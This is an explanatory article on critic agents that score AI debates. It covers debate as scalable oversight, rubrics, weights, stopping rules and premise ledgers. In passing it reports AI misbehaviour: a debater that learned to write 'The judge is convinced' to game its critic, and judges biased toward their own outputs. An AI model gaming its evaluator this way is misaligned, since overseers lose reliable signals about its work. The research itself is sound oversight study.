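# Critic agents in AI debates: scoring both sides, stopping early, and checking the critic

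## What does a critic do in a debate between AI models?

In a debate between AI models, two language models (programs that generate text), called the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question. A third, the critic, reads the exchange and scores each debater's case without arguing for either side. In many systems, it also ends the debate and returns the answer. Researchers have no settled name for this role and also use judge, moderator, adjudicator and verifier. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists the judge, the verifier and the moderator as separate roles, although their duties overlap across systems.

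This arrangement draws on research into two uses of debate, supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks them and getting better answers from the models.

### Debate as supervision

People train AI systems partly by judging their outputs, and this stops working once the outputs are too hard for people to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a second AI system should look for the faults. In their zero-sum game, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and agents that train by playing against each other should move towards it.

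Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at every step, so the debate continues until one agent has nothing left that could change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge already feels sure. Any system that lets a critic stop the debate when the critic is confident loses some protection against stopping too early.

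The paper uses an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, to explain why a weak judge might be enough. Let *H* be a judge that can check a statement *q* quickly. Alone, it can settle only easy questions, *H(q)*. If one agent can supply evidence *x*, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* holds", which covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent can reply, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H(q, x, y)* holds". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both agents play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

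For example, Alice might state how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime without having to count any primes. This relies on the debaters playing perfectly and the judge making no mistakes on the last step, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

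The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a machine as the critic, an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, and the critic chose whichever claimed digit it scored higher. Its accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, which is a good reason to have both debaters commit to their answers before the debate starts.

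In this tradition, debate is used mostly during training. Once the agents have learned to argue honestly, one of them can answer without a debate. The critic's verdict is therefore a training signal, and the debaters are under constant pressure to find whatever sways it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes such training with an AI critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task. A debater that trained without an opponent learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced". When the researchers weakened the critic, adding a rebuttal turn nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger critic and one fewer turn.

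### Debate as a route to better answers

The second line of work began without a critic. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of one model the same problem, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to update its own. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the other's working, the first changed its answer to 560 and then to 595, the correct total. No copy is assigned a side and there is no referee, so the final answer is whatever the copies converge on. With three copies and two rounds, this method beat both a single model and a simple majority vote on arithmetic.

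Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, though, because models can agree on a mistake. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) addressed a related problem, that a model reviewing its own answer tends to keep it once it has become confident, whether the answer is right or wrong. They told a second debater to disagree with the first and added a judge that could end the debate after any round. One test question was how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times its radius. A model reviewing its own work kept the intuitive answer, three. In the debate, the opposing debater pointed out the extra turn that comes from travelling around the larger circle, and the judge chose the correct answer, four.

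According to Tillmann, later systems mostly settle the answer by majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus. Almost all of them also cap the number of rounds.

The two lines of research therefore need different things from a critic. When debate is used for supervision, the critic has to be trustworthy even though the debaters know more than it does, and speed matters less. When debate is used to improve answers, the critic is often the same model as the debaters, its verdict is the final answer, and every unnecessary round costs money. Stopping early is attractive mainly because it avoids that expense, but the supervision research's worry that the wrong side may be persuasive still applies when the aim is to save a round.

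### One debate from question to verdict

For example, if the claim is that a scheduling tool cut missed clinic appointments by 30%, the system assigns one debater to argue for it and another to argue against it. Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their own answers, even the same one. Many later experiments assign the sides, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer and the critic has to choose between opposing answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) do this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also ask the critic for its answer before the debate, to separate what it learned from the debate from what it already knew.

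The side for the claim needs three premises, that is, claims on which its conclusion depends:

- P1: misses fell from 20% of appointments to 14%.
- P2: nothing else that changed at the time explains the fall.
- P3: the same clinics were counted before and after.

P1 supports the 30% figure, since a drop of six points from twenty is 30%. P2 supports the word "cut", because without it there is no reason to connect the fall to the tool. P3 rules out a fall that comes only from a change in which clinics are counted. All three are key premises, because the verdict can change if any one of them is false.

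The side against replies that text reminders began in the same month. This completes one round, in which each debater takes one turn. The reply challenges P2, not P1 or P3. It doesn't refute P2 by itself, since the reminders could have had very little effect, but it is an objection that the side for needs to answer.

Systems differ on whether one debater sees the other's turn in a round before writing its own. In Carro and colleagues' debates, both write at once because earlier work found that a critic can favour whoever speaks second. In both setups, the critic scores the two sides from the transcript, the record of everything the debaters have written so far. It usually follows a rubric, a written set of criteria, and combines its marks into one side score for each debater. It may instead give a probability that each side is right.

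The critic then decides whether to continue the debate or stop. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the critics were people judging debates about stories they had not read. After each round, a judge gave probabilities for the two answers and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Another round is therefore worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise log₂(*p*) by more than 0.05. A judge who continues twice and finishes at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42, while one who stops at the outset with 50% on each answer scores −1.

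In the clinic debate, a critic that stops after the first round leaves the point about reminders unanswered. The critic has to guess whether a second round would bring figures from clinics that used the tool and sent no reminders, or only repeat the same assertion at greater length. When the critic stops the debate, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the system returns a verdict on the claim as worded. If the tool caused half of the fall and the reminders caused the other half, the side against the claim should win, even though the tool helped.

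### Three jobs, and how they come apart

The critic in that debate scored both sides, decided when to stop, and decided who was right. These are separate skills, because a critic could rate every argument sensibly and still stop the debate before the side arguing in favor had answered, or stop at a good moment and pick the wrong side.

*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence. It divides the work in a similar way, into monitoring the debate, controlling its length and adjudicating the answer, although the critic's monitoring produces no explicit score. Two copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, debated for up to five rounds without assigned sides, and a third copy acted as critic, first with instructions only and then after training. On 500 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the right answer came up in 385 debates with the untrained critic, but the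 critic returned a wrong answer in 77 of those. After training, the right answer came up in only 351 debates, perhaps because the critic was stopping them sooner, but the critic returned a wrong answer in just 15 of those. Overall accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.2%, because the critic had become much better at choosing the right answer when it came up.

They also tested the trained critic on one job at a time. When debates were fixed at three rounds and the critic only chose the answer, accuracy on the same benchmark was 63.6%. When it only chose when to stop and a majority vote supplied the answer, accuracy was 62.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, the critic that only chose answers scored 62.0%, below the 68.8% of the untrained critic doing all the jobs. One possible explanation is that the critic was trained to answer when it chose to stop, and it often would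 not have chosen to stop at the third round. The models are small by current standards, so the exact gaps may not hold for larger ones. Still, a good result for a whole system does not show which jobs its critic does well.

### What "independent" can mean

Papers often describe the critic as independent, and the word covers at least four different properties.

An independent critic can mean one that works in a separate context. It starts a fresh session and sees only the transcript, with none of the instructions or drafts that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for this because a model reviewing its work in the same session tends to approve it. However, a reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found an F1 score of 28.6% for fresh-session review and 27.1% for same-session review, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). F1 combines the share of real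 errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A fresh session takes little extra effort, so there is no strong reason to skip it, but it is a weak basis for calling a critic independent.

A critic can judge a debate without having a stake in either side. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses an adjudicator that makes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see the debaters' personas. Even a neutral critic can determine the outcome through the rubric it applies. In the paper's debates on whether free will exists, an empiricist debater dominated when the adjudicator scored logic alone, while a debater arguing from the supernatural came out ahead when it scored by a duty-based ethics, although the arguments were similar in both cases. The same model, o4-mini, played every role in these experiments.

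A critic can judge a debate without knowing which model is speaking. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave work labelled as their own an average score of about 4.9 and work labelled as another's about 4.5, while the true source made almost no difference. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing the names from the debaters' responses as a remedy. The critic in the clinic debate needs to know which side a statement supports, but not which model wrote it.

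Finally, it can mean a different model family, either from another developer or with another design. This is the most demanding of the four, and the only one that addresses errors that models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes critics that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have made the same mistake, especially when the answer comes from a model in their own family. Liang and colleagues advise using one model for every role or a critic that differs from both debaters, so that the critic doesn't share a model with only one side.

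Even a critic from a different model family is less independent than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI critics. By the standard formula for the number of independent votes in a correlated group, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), ten such critics count as about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse result, with nine critics from seven families providing about as much information as two to two and a half independent ones. Suppose most current models tend to credit a fall in missed appointments to whichever change the transcript describes at greatest length. A critic in a fresh session, with no stake in the debate and no names shown to it, would have the same tendency, and a replacement from another company quite possibly would too.

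## How does a critic score each side?

A critic can read the whole transcript and give each side one score, or it can score smaller pieces of the debate and combine the results. Scoring smaller pieces makes it easier to trace a side's score to something a debater wrote, but it also makes the outcome depend on the rule for combining the scores.

### One number per side

In *SocraSynth*, Chang (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 debate whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. Three models then acted as critics and gave each side a single mark from 1 to 10 on each of five topics. The side for regulation won 37–32, 36–33 and 39–32. Chang then repeated the scoring with the roles reversed, presenting the case against regulation as the main argument and the case for it as the reply. This time the side for regulation scored 38–38, 39–36 and 38–33. The first result is a tie,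 though Chang counts it as a win for regulation. That critic, the older model text-davinci-003, gave the case against regulation six more points than it had before the roles were reversed. Because each topic received only a single mark, the scores do not show which judgment changed.

Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025) keep the single number in *CourtEval* but have agents debate it. A grader scores a text and gives reasons, one agent attacks the score, another answers the attack, and the grader then revises the score if the arguments warrant it. They tested this on summaries and chat replies, not on debates. With GPT-4o in every role, the grader's scores on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, had an average rank correlation of 0.621 with the human ratings. A similar system with an attacker and no defender reached 0.592, and a single grader reached 0.517. The defender may help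 because an agent told to attack a score will find fault with a good one too. In a debate, the procedure would add at least three model calls each time the critic scored a side.

### Rubrics with several criteria

Most designs score each side on separate criteria. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a critic score each side from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria, which are emotional appeal, clarity, the arrangement of the argument, and relevance to the topic. The side with the higher total wins. None of the criteria covers whether a side's claims are true, so a side that makes false claims can still earn all 4 points.

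Wang and colleagues therefore add two measures that they call objective. For fact authenticity, a model splits each turn into single factual claims, searches the web for evidence, and marks each claim true, false or unknown. The score is the share marked true, so an unknown claim lowers it as much as a false one. For logical validity, a model translates the argument into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "all junk food causes health problems", and calculates the share of conclusions that follow from the premises.

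A valid argument can still rest on a bad premise. In the paper's worked example, a debater argues that schools should ban junk food because it harms health. The translation includes the premise "If something causes health issues, it should be banned". With this premise, the conclusion follows and the argument passes, although few people would accept the premise if it were applied to cars. A second conclusion, that schools' duty to promote health requires the ban, also passes, although the premise cited for it states only the duty.

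In the published results, the overall score is the plain average of all six measures, so the four subjective criteria carry two-thirds of the weight. Three people with debating experience rated both sides of 100 debates. The overall score had a correlation of 0.643 with their ratings, compared with 0.394 for an earlier system, Debatrix. Emotional appeal alone had a correlation of 0.445, and fact authenticity alone only 0.230. Tuning the weights to match these raters would probably mean giving fact authenticity less weight, so agreement with human ratings is a weak test of whether a rubric favours the truth.

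The criteria also overlap more than you would expect from their names. When Wang and colleagues trained a debater to do well on emotional appeal alone, it averaged 0.650 on the two objective measures, compared with 0.615 when they trained on fact authenticity alone.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a rubric for Public Forum, an American school debating format. The critic rates one side at a time, from 1 to 5, on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. The passing mark is 27 out of 30, so a side that scores 2 on evidence and 5 on everything else passes. That may be reasonable for a school contest, but in the clinic debate it would let a courteous, well-organised side pass with little evidence for its claim.

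A critic that scores after every round needs criteria for a single turn as well as for a whole case. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), the critic scores each reply from 1 to 10 on how precisely it locates an error in the other argument, whether the debater holds or changes its position because of evidence, and whether the reply adds anything new. Repetition scores low, so a second turn in the clinic debate that only repeated the claim that the tool reduced missed appointments would do badly, however well the debater phrased it.

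Designers also have to choose how to ask for scores. The critic in *R-Debater* (2025) grades each type of argument as poor, general, good or excellent. This avoids the false precision of a score like 7.5, but designers still have to decide how many "good" grades equal one "excellent". *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) saves calls by getting four scores (quantity, quality, manner and relation) from a single one, but the critic's earlier scores can then influence its later ones.

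### D3: a rubric, a panel and a budget

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, combine a rubric with a panel and a limit on spending. Their debaters defend two answers to the same question, and the system has to pick the answer that people preferred. A critic, which they call the judge, scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria:

- relevance to the question
- accuracy and use of credible sources
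- depth and completeness
- clarity and logical flow
- strength of reasoning and factual support
- success in answering the opponent's points

The side score is the sum, at most 120. After the debate, five more critics ("jurors") read the transcript and vote. Each has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker. The first critic's side scores decide the verdict only if the vote is tied, which should be rare with five voters.

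D3 comes in two versions. In the one-round version, three debaters per side write arguments in parallel, the system merges each side's arguments into one case, and the critic scores the two cases. In the multi-round version, one debater per side argues for up to five rounds and sees the critic's feedback between rounds. After each round, the system ends the debate if the difference between the two sides' scores has stabilized or the debate has exceeded its budget of tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for.

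The table gives results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. ChatEval is an earlier system in which critics with different personas discuss the answers.

| System | Agreement with people | Tokens per evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, no debate | 72.5% | 850 | $0.09 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 | $0.28 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
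| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

D3's lead over the single critic was similar on two other benchmarks. Using several rounds instead of one added 1.2 points on MT-Bench and took about 50% more tokens.

The panel seems to account for more of the gain than the debate does. With one juror and no persona, agreement was 72.5%, the same as for a single critic with no debate. Five jurors raised it to 81.3%, and giving them personas raised it to 85.1%. Harrasse and colleagues may have reused the no-debate result as their one-juror figure, in which case they didn't separately test what the debate adds. The evaluator model also matters. With Llama-3-70B, the one-round version scored 73.9%, barely ahead of ChatEval's 73.1%.

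In 1,200 multi-round debates, 58% ended by the second round, and the average length was 2.71 rounds. Stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than running five fixed rounds. When the researchers made debates continue past the stopping point, the verdict changed in 6% of cases, mostly ties. They also report 92% accuracy for this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 86.3% in their main results.

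A settled score difference may be less meaningful than it appears. The critic sees its previous scores in the prompt before it scores again, so the difference could settle because the critic is repeating them. Another prompt instructs the critic to aim for feedback that will make later scores diverge, so the critic partly produces the gap it measures.

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that taking the best of several debaters per side widens the expected score gap between a better and a worse answer. The proof fails when scores have a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 20. A debater for the better answer scores 20 with probability 0.8 and 10 otherwise, while a debater for the worse answer scores 20 half the time and 10 otherwise. Their expected scores are 18 and 15. With the best of three debaters on each side, the expected scores rise to 19.92 and 18.75. The gap shrinks from 3 points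 to about 1.2 because the better side had less room to improve.

### The weights can decide the winner

D3 adds its six criteria without weighting them. Other systems give some criteria more weight, and that choice can settle the debate.

Suppose that in the clinic debate the side for the claim has a tidy argument but little to show that nothing else explains the fall in missed appointments. The side against it has dated records of the text reminders. The critic scores both out of 10:

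| Criterion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 6 |
| Evidence | 5 | 8 |
| Responsiveness | 6 | 7 |

With weights of 0.4 on logic, 0.4 on evidence and 0.2 on responsiveness, the side against wins:

- For: 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4
- Against: 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.0

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the side for the claim wins:

- For: 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.0
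- Against: 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.6

The transcript and the critic's marks are the same in both cases, so the winner depends only on the weights. If the weight on responsiveness stays at 0.2, the winner changes when the weight on logic passes 0.52.

The choice of weights can change the winner unless one side scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. Weights reflect a judgment about what matters, so whoever sets them should do so before seeing the transcript. For a causal claim like this one, there is a good case for weighting evidence heavily, because a neat argument from P1, P2 and P3 is worth little if nobody has shown that P2 is true. A system could also compute the verdict under several reasonable sets of weights and treat the debate as too close to call if the winner changes.

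Some evidence supports fixing the criteria in advance. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), critics wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. Two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%.

### Scoring each objection and its reply

The adjudicator that Giovannelli and Kent built scores one exchange at a time. A challenger raises an objection to a specific part of the other debater's position, and the defender refutes it, concedes it or defers. The critic gives each of them a logic score *L* and an ethics score *E*, both between 0 and 1. The user chooses weights *w_L* and *w_E* that add up to 1, and the combined scores are:

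- challenger: *σ_c* = *w_L* × *L_c* + *w_E* × *E_c*
- defender: *σ_d* = *w_L* × *L_d* + *w_E* × *E_d*

The verdict on the exchange depends on a threshold, *τ*:

- **critique valid** if *σ_c* − *σ_d* ≥ *τ*
- **rebuttal valid** if *σ_d* − *σ_c* ≥ *τ*
- **unresolved** otherwise

Suppose the challenger gets 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, the defender gets 0.6 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. With weights of 0.7 on logic and 0.3 on ethics, the challenger's total is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71 and the defender's is 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63. The difference of 0.08 is below the threshold, so the exchange is unresolved. With these scores, the critique is valid if the weight on logic is at least 0.75, and the rebuttal is valid if that weight is at most 0.25.

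The weights therefore matter here as much as in a rubric for the whole case, but the threshold lets the critic leave a close exchange unresolved. For the clinic claim, the ethics weight should be zero, because whether the tool cut missed appointments is not an ethical question. If the challenger gets 0.70 for pointing to the reminders and the defender gets 0.65 for replying that few patients read them, the exchange over P2 stays unresolved.

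Each verdict then changes the defender's position. After a valid critique, the defender has to weaken some part of it. After an unresolved exchange, the defender has to record a new uncertainty, and after a valid rebuttal the part under attack gets stronger. From the updated position the system computes the strength of the debater's main thesis, which by default is

average strength of its claims × *n* / (*n* + 1),

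where *n* is the number of claims. The second factor rewards breadth, sometimes too much. Three claims with a strength of 0.8 give 0.60, while ten claims at 0.7 give about 0.64, so a debater can gain by piling up weaker claims.

An average also doesn't work when every claim has to be true. If the side for the scheduling tool enters P1 and P3 at 0.9 and P2 at 0.2, its thesis gets a strength of 0.50. Giovannelli and Kent suggest reading these strengths as probabilities, but then a conclusion that needs all three premises can have a probability of at most 0.2. Their system does prevent claims further down from being stronger than the weakest thing they depend on, but it exempts the thesis from this rule.

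### Scoring each reason: CRIT

Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, describes a procedure that scores every reason separately and can follow a reason back to its source. Chang designed it for judging articles and later applied it to debates. It is called CRIT, for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template, and has eight steps:

1. Identify the claim.
2. Find the reasons that support it.
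3. For each reason, ask what the evidence is and whether it is a theory, an opinion, a statistic or a claim from another source. If it comes from another source, run CRIT on that source. Otherwise, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the reason supports the claim (its validity) and how credible the source is.
4. Find rival reasons, that is, reasons against the claim.
5. Rate the rival reasons in the same way.
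6. Combine the ratings into one score.
7. Explain the ratings.
8. Consider whether they would change in another context, such as a different time or country.

In step 6, Chang multiplies each reason's validity by its credibility, then averages the products across all reasons, both supporting and rival. The paper's example is a passage that argues for regulating advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 found three reasons and rated one 8 out of 10 for both validity and credibility, and the other two 9 out of 10 for both. The products are 0.64, 0.81 and 0.81, and their average is 75%, the score that Chang reports.

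That figure leaves out the rival reason, that such rules are hard to put into practice, which GPT-3 had rated 6 and 6. Including it, as the formula requires, gives 65.5%. More seriously, the formula adds rival reasons to the score when it should count them against the claim. A rival reason with perfect ratings would raise the score to 81.5%, so a very strong objection would make the claim look stronger. Anyone using CRIT to score a debate would need to subtract the rival reasons or report them separately.

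The recursion in step 3 is the most useful part. In the clinic debate, the critic would start with the statement that missed appointments fell from 20% to 14%, then examine the report that gave those figures, and then the appointment records. This can reveal that a precise number has no evidence behind it. But the work grows quickly. If every document offers three reasons and each reason cites another document, going three levels deep means examining 39 reasons.

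*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) uses a more compact form of CRIT. The critics see an argument, the passages it cites and a little context. They score the argument for evidence, coherence and relevance, then average the three scores. In a swap test on 100 arguments, the scores changed by an average of only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the scores are stable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

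### What a score can mean

A critic's score for a side can describe how well the side argued, how strong its evidence is, or how likely it is to be right. Papers often switch between these meanings without explanation, although a verdict on a factual question needs a score for how likely each side is to be right.

Good arguing is weak evidence that a side is right when debaters are told to win or persuade, because a capable model will then write a good case for whichever side it gets. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the main objective and forbade them to concede, and the D3 prompts call for rhetoric and persuasion. Suppose a critic gives high marks for arguing to 80% of the sides that are right and 70% of those that are wrong. If the two sides are initially equally likely to be right, a high mark raises the probability that a side is right from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8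 + 0.7), or about 53%.

Some critics are told to ignore whether a debater's position is correct. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the evaluator instead rates how well the debater justified its position and kept to its role. *The Confident Liar* (2026) also includes keeping to the assigned role among its criteria. Scoring this is a sensible way to test whether a debater follows instructions, but in a debate about facts, a debater could lose marks for admitting that it had lost a key premise, even if that admission was the most informative thing it wrote.

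Chang scores "reasonableness" in *SocraSynth* because many of the questions, such as whether Elon Musk should have bought Twitter, have no agreed answer. In *TRACE*, a later account of how to record and check reasoning, Chang and Chang (2026) hold that no objective scale of reasoning quality exists and that their scores measure only compliance with stated rules and thresholds. That description also fits most side scores in this field.

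Strength of evidence comes closer to the probability of being right, but the two can differ. The side against the clinic claim may have excellent evidence that the reminders began in the same month and none about how many appointments they saved. The transcript also contains only the evidence the debaters chose to present. The probability also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If most scheduling tools cut missed appointments by about 5%, a claim of 30% needs better evidence than a claim of 6%.

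Rescaling a critic's scores doesn't turn them into probabilities. Scores of 7.0 and 6.6 can't mean that the sides have a 70% and a 66% chance of being right, because those add up to more than 100%. Dividing each score by their sum gives about 51% and 49%, but this assumes that a lead of 0.4 means very little, and for a careful critic it might mean a lot. Finding out requires running the critic on many debates with known answers and counting how often the side with a lead of that size was right.

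### Limits on what the critic sees and adds

Several systems restrict the critic so that it scores only the arguments. D3 and *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* hide the debaters' identities from it, though a debater's style may still reveal which model it is.

Another restriction is to require quotations. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells debaters to quote every disagreement and answer it directly, and warns that the critic will penalise new arguments that ignore the other side's points. Requiring quotations would also make the critic's own explanations easier to check. If a critic writes that the side for the tool dealt with the reminders, a reader has to reread the debate to verify it, but a program can check whether a quoted reply appears in the transcript. In D3, 94% of 500 juror explanations referred to the transcript, although the researchers did not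 report how often the passage supported the vote.

The guidance also ranks evidence, with specific statistics and named cases first, then expert testimony with clear sources, then general examples. An invented statistic looks as specific as a real one, so the ranking is only reliable if someone checks the figures.

Giovannelli and Kent's critic may not make arguments, but the original CRIT has no such rule. In step 4, its critic thinks up the rival reasons itself. This is necessary with a single article, but in a debate the opposing debater can supply them. If the critic thinks of a good answer to the point about reminders and credits it to the side that favors the tool, the critic is arguing for that side, and the other debater has no chance to reply.

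The rule can make verdicts less reliable. Suppose the clinics changed their definition of a missed appointment halfway through the year, and neither debater notices. A critic that notices but isn't allowed to mention the change will return a verdict it has reason to doubt. It would be better to let the critic ask both debaters about the change and give them a round to answer. D3's critic could do this in the feedback it already sends both sides between rounds, but D3 uses that feedback to help each side strengthen its case.

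## When is a key premise resolved?

A side score sums up a whole case, so it may not show which points are still in dispute. If the side arguing for the scheduling tool leads by 7.0 to 6.6, its lead may rest on two premises that the debaters have settled and a third that neither has mentioned. To use the premises to decide when to end a debate, a critic needs a ledger (a running list of the premises with a mark beside each) and a rule for when those marks justify stopping.

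### From transcript to ledger

The critic, or a separate model, extracts the claims on which each conclusion depends and words each one so that it can be true or false by itself. It then links them to the conclusion, noting which premises the conclusion needs together and which would support it alone. Finally, it marks each premise established, refuted or open, and records why. After the first round of the clinic debate, the ledger might look like this:

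| Premise | What it supports | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: misses fell from 20% to 14% | the 30% figure | open | nobody has checked the records |
| P2: nothing else explains the fall | the word "cut" | open | the point about reminders awaits a reply |
| P3: the same clinics were counted | a fair comparison | open | nobody has discussed it |

The debaters in Giovannelli and Kent's system keep a similar record of their own positions. Each position is a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and every item lists what it depends on. When a debater retracts an item, its strength drops to zero and the program recalculates the strength of every item that depends on it. The strength of an item with no support can't rise above a fixed cap. The debates run for a set number of rounds, five in the experiments, so changes in these records never end a debate early.

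The list of key premises can be wrong before the debate starts. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, which checks claims about COVID-19. Before each debate, a model is supposed to list the premises that must hold for the claim to be true. For the false claim that heart muscle damage is *not* associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients, the model listed seven premises. One was that these patients have detectable signs of heart muscle damage in their blood, which, if true, would count against the claim. Another was that patients with existing heart conditions have no more damage than other patients, which the claim doesn't require.

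A critic that treated all seven as necessary could reject the claim over an irrelevant point. One way to catch such errors is to ask, for each premise, whether the claim could still be true if that premise were false. If so, the premise isn't necessary, though it may still support the claim.

### Grounds for marking a premise

The strongest ground for treating a premise as resolved is evidence that someone other than the debaters has checked. If a program counts the misses in the appointment records, P1 is about as settled as a debate can make it. The debater instructions in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) put decisive tests first and verified quotations second. A decisive test is one that would reverse the result if it failed, such as a search for a counterexample. This order makes sense because a verified quotation shows only that a document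 contains certain words.

PROClaim uses a looser check. A model rates each piece of evidence from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system admits the evidence if the two ratings multiply to more than 0.5. For example, a study with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 is admitted because its product is 0.54. This filters out poor sources, but it doesn't test whether the evidence supports the premise, so it shouldn't be enough to mark a premise established.

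A concession is good evidence when a debater is instructed to win, because such a debater has no reason to give up a premise it could defend. This also makes concessions rare. Chowdhury and colleagues searched their transcripts for phrases such as "I concede" and found about one per 33,000 words from the side for the claim and one per 100,000 from the side against. A critic that waited for concessions would almost never stop a debate early.

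Developers can get more concessions by telling debaters to accept good points, but each concession is then weaker evidence that the point is correct, because models tend to agree with what they read. Even a sincere concession shows only that the debaters agree. For example, both could accept P3 without knowing that two clinics had dropped out of the count.

An unanswered objection is much weaker evidence. The debater may have had no answer, run out of space, or judged the objection irrelevant. If a debater raises ten objections in one turn, the other side will probably leave some unanswered, whatever their merit. If the side arguing for the tool never replies about the reminders, its silence shows that P2 lacks support, but not that the reminders caused the fall, so P2 should stay open.

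If P2 is still open when the debate has to end, the verdict depends on which side had the burden of proof. Under the usual rule, the claim loses because its side hasn't met that burden. PROClaim instead counts the claim as supported if its final critics find the evidence inconclusive, a rule Chowdhury and colleagues compare to the presumption of innocence. Either rule can work, but the system should report when a claim won or lost by default.

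The last ground is the critic's own judgment that an objection beat its reply, or the reverse, by some margin, as in Giovannelli and Kent's three-way verdict. This ground is always available, but it is only as reliable as the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates on code, logic and mathematics, concludes that the critic was probably accepting whatever objections the opposing debater raised, even though the researchers had told it to verify the solution itself. The critic and the opposing debater came from the same model family, which may have made the problem worse. A critic that accepts objections this way would mark P2 refuted as soon as somebody mentioned the reminders.

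### The exact stopping condition

Let *V* be the rule that determines the verdict from which premises are true and which are false. The critic can stop when *V* gives the same verdict however the open premises turn out. This excludes contradictory outcomes, such as two premises both being true when they give different totals for the same month.

In the clinic debate, the claim needs all three premises:

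*V* = for the claim, if P1 and P2 and P3 are all true; otherwise against.

| P1 | P2 | P3 | Verdicts still possible | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | refuted | open | against | yes |
| established | open | established | for, against | no |
| established | established | established | for | yes |

Refuting P2 therefore settles the matter, and the critic never has to look at the appointment records. Upholding the claim takes all three premises.

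Now suppose the side for the tool adds a second line of support, a trial at clinics that sent no reminders. It depends on two premises:

- T1: clinics with the tool had 30% fewer misses than clinics without it.
- T2: the researchers chose at random which clinics got the tool.

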